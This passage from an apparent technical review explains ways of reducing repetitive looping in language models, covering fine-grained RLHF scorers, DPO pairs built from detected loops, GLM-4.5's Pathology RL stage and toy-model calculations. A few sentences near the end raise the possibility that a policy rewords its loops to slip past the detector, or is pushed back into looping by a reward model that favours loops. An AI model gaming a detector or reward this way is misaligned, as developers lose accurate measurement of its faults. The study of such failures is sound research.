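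Human annotators ranked the two RLHF methods in the same order. They found slightly fewer errors in the merged category from the policy with separate scorers than from the starting model, but Wu and colleagues describe this improvement as little or none. The method therefore mainly improved factual accuracy.

The policy trained on a single preference score made more errors in the merged category than the starting model did. This is one of the few results in which a reward learned from human comparisons increased a category of errors that includes repetition. The paper gives no separate figure for repetition, though, so the increase may have come entirely from irrelevant text. The preference reward model was also weak, predicting only 57.2% of human choices correctly.

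Changing the weights had a much larger effect. Raising the weight of the merged category from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the fault-free share from 51.3% to 63.7%, but made the answers a quarter shorter, less complete and less accurate. Removing this scorer halved the fault-free share and increased the average answer length to 179. The policy in that run copied long stretches from the passages, which is a fault of relevance rather than looping.

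The scorer classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly. The team examined 20 of its mistakes, and all concerned whether background information was relevant. None involved repetition, which may have been easy to recognise or very rare. A scorer trained only on repetition would give a clearer result, but it would need enough repetitive answers to learn from.

### Preference pairs built from looping answers

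If people or a program prefer answer $y_j$ to answer $y_k$ for prompt $x$, the loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) is

$$L(\theta) = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k|x)}\right)$$

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with the score replaced by $\beta$ times the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

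If the rejected answer is a long loop, small changes in each token's probability are enough to lower the loss substantially. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13 once the two log-probabilities have moved apart by 20. For a loop of 1,000 tokens, the policy can do this by making each token about 2% less probable. A ten-token sentence then becomes about 18% less likely to repeat each time, so the probability of long loops should fall more than that of short ones.

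Kutalev and Markoff built such pairs for two of their own models, with 7 and 29 billion parameters, following a method from the 2024 report on the DeepSeek LLM models. They searched an archive of answers for two faults:

- A repetition is a string of more than 20 characters that occurs at least seven times in an answer, or one of more than 100 characters that occurs at least twice in a row.
- A cycle is repeated text that continues until the model runs out of context.

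They then generated answers with neither fault to the same prompts and marked these as preferred. This gave about 40,000 pairs without humans judging the individual answers.

DPO works best on text that the model being trained might write itself, and some of the answers would have been improbable for that model. The researchers therefore filtered the pairs by perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text's tokens low probabilities. They kept a pair only if both answers had a perplexity below the 95th percentile of the model's own answers for that type of task. This left about 7,000 pairs for the smaller model and 6,000 for the larger one. The filter probably removed few looping answers for being improbable, because language models give repeated text a high probability.

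| Model | Cycles before | Cycles after | Repetitions before | Repetitions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.19% | 0.42% | 11.7% | 3.55% |
| 29 billion parameters | 9.41% | 2.42% | 20.43% | 8.71% |

Cycles fell by a factor of 5.2 in the smaller model and 3.9 in the larger one. Repetitions fell less, by factors of 3.3 and 2.3. This difference fits the calculation that long loops are easier for DPO to remove, but the paper does not test this explanation.

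The test prompts were ones that tend to make these models loop, so ordinary users would see less looping both before and after. The paper does not give the number of test prompts, and it reports only one trained model of each size. Looping answers are also usually longer than normal ones, so the models may partly have learned to write less. Comparing answer lengths would help separate the two effects. The researchers checked standard benchmarks when choosing the training settings and accepted only models whose scores had not fallen noticeably. They report no human comparison of answer quality for these two models.

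A policy could also have switched to rewording its loops, as in the collapse that Cheng and colleagues logged. The table would not show this, because the same definitions selected the training pairs and measured the result. DPO gives a policy less reason to switch than a penalty during reinforcement learning does, because DPO never rewards the policy for trying new answers. But the pairs don't teach the policy that a reworded loop is bad.

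### Training on the prompts that cause loops

Reinforcement learning can also focus on prompts that trigger loops. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on the language model of that name, describes a final training stage called Pathology RL that targets excessive repetition, mixed languages and formatting mistakes. These faults often occur in less than 1% of outputs, so a penalty for them seldom applies during ordinary training. The developers therefore collected prompts that were highly likely to cause the faults and applied the penalties on those prompts.

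The toy model shows why this should take fewer updates. On prompts where 20% of answers loop, a one-point penalty with a step size of 1 cuts the share to 2% in about 50 updates, whereas going from 1% to 0.1% takes 905. If the change in log-odds from those 50 updates carried over fully to ordinary prompts, it would lower a looping share of 1% to about 0.08%.

Another reason GRPO gains is that the penalty affects only groups that contain a loop. When 20% of responses loop, 83% of groups of eight contain at least one, compared with 8% when 1% of responses loop.

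The benefit depends on how well the change carries over to other prompts. Prompts that cause loops may share unusual features, such as long lists or calculations, and the policy could learn to avoid loops only on prompts with those features. *GLM-4.5* states that the stage further reduced the remaining faults but gives no before-and-after rates. It also does not specify whether a rule or a model detected the repetition, although the wider training used rules, a reward model trained on human preferences, and feedback from other models.

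### Cost, coverage and evidence

Preference pairs from looping answers are the cheapest option for developers who already have an archive of model outputs. The detector labels them automatically, and the perplexity filter let Kutalev and Markoff reuse one collection for two models. Marking individual faults takes people no longer than comparing answers. Wu and colleagues paid about $1.65 per question for either kind of label, and annotators needed about six minutes. At that rate, the 3,353 answers used to train and check their scorers cost roughly $5,500. However, each new task needs its own fault definitions, and relabelling needs new comparisons whenever the policy's outputs move far from the text people have already judged.

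The detector for the DPO pairs catches a loop such as "on attempt 12 let me check the sum once more" repeated with 13, 14 and so on, which a penalty on runs of 40 tokens misses. The text between the numbers is over 20 characters long, and seven copies are enough to trigger the detector. It doesn't flag a four-line proof by cases, because the longer phrases occur only four times, but it would count a proof with eight such cases as a fault. It also misses loops that change their wording every time.

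Human labels can cover those loops if the annotators see them. How well they cover stock phrases depends on the labeling task. An annotator who marks repetition within one answer has no reason to mark "pls halp", which appears there only once. An annotator who compares hundreds of summaries from the same policy may notice the phrase and start to reject it. OpenAI's comparisons could therefore have trained its reward model to penalize a fault that nobody had defined in advance, but only if enough of the competing summaries lacked the phrase.

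The DPO trial has the strongest evidence because it measured loops directly in two models. But those models had only been through supervised fine-tuning, so a learned reward had not caused their loops. If a DPO-trained model is later trained against a reward model that favours loops, they can become common again. In the toy model, with looping answers scoring one point higher and a step size of 1, a policy that starts with loops in 2.19% of its answers reaches 50% after about 52 updates, while one that starts at 0.42% takes about 248. DPO training would therefore only delay the increase, unless the KL penalty were strong enough to keep the policy near its new starting point.
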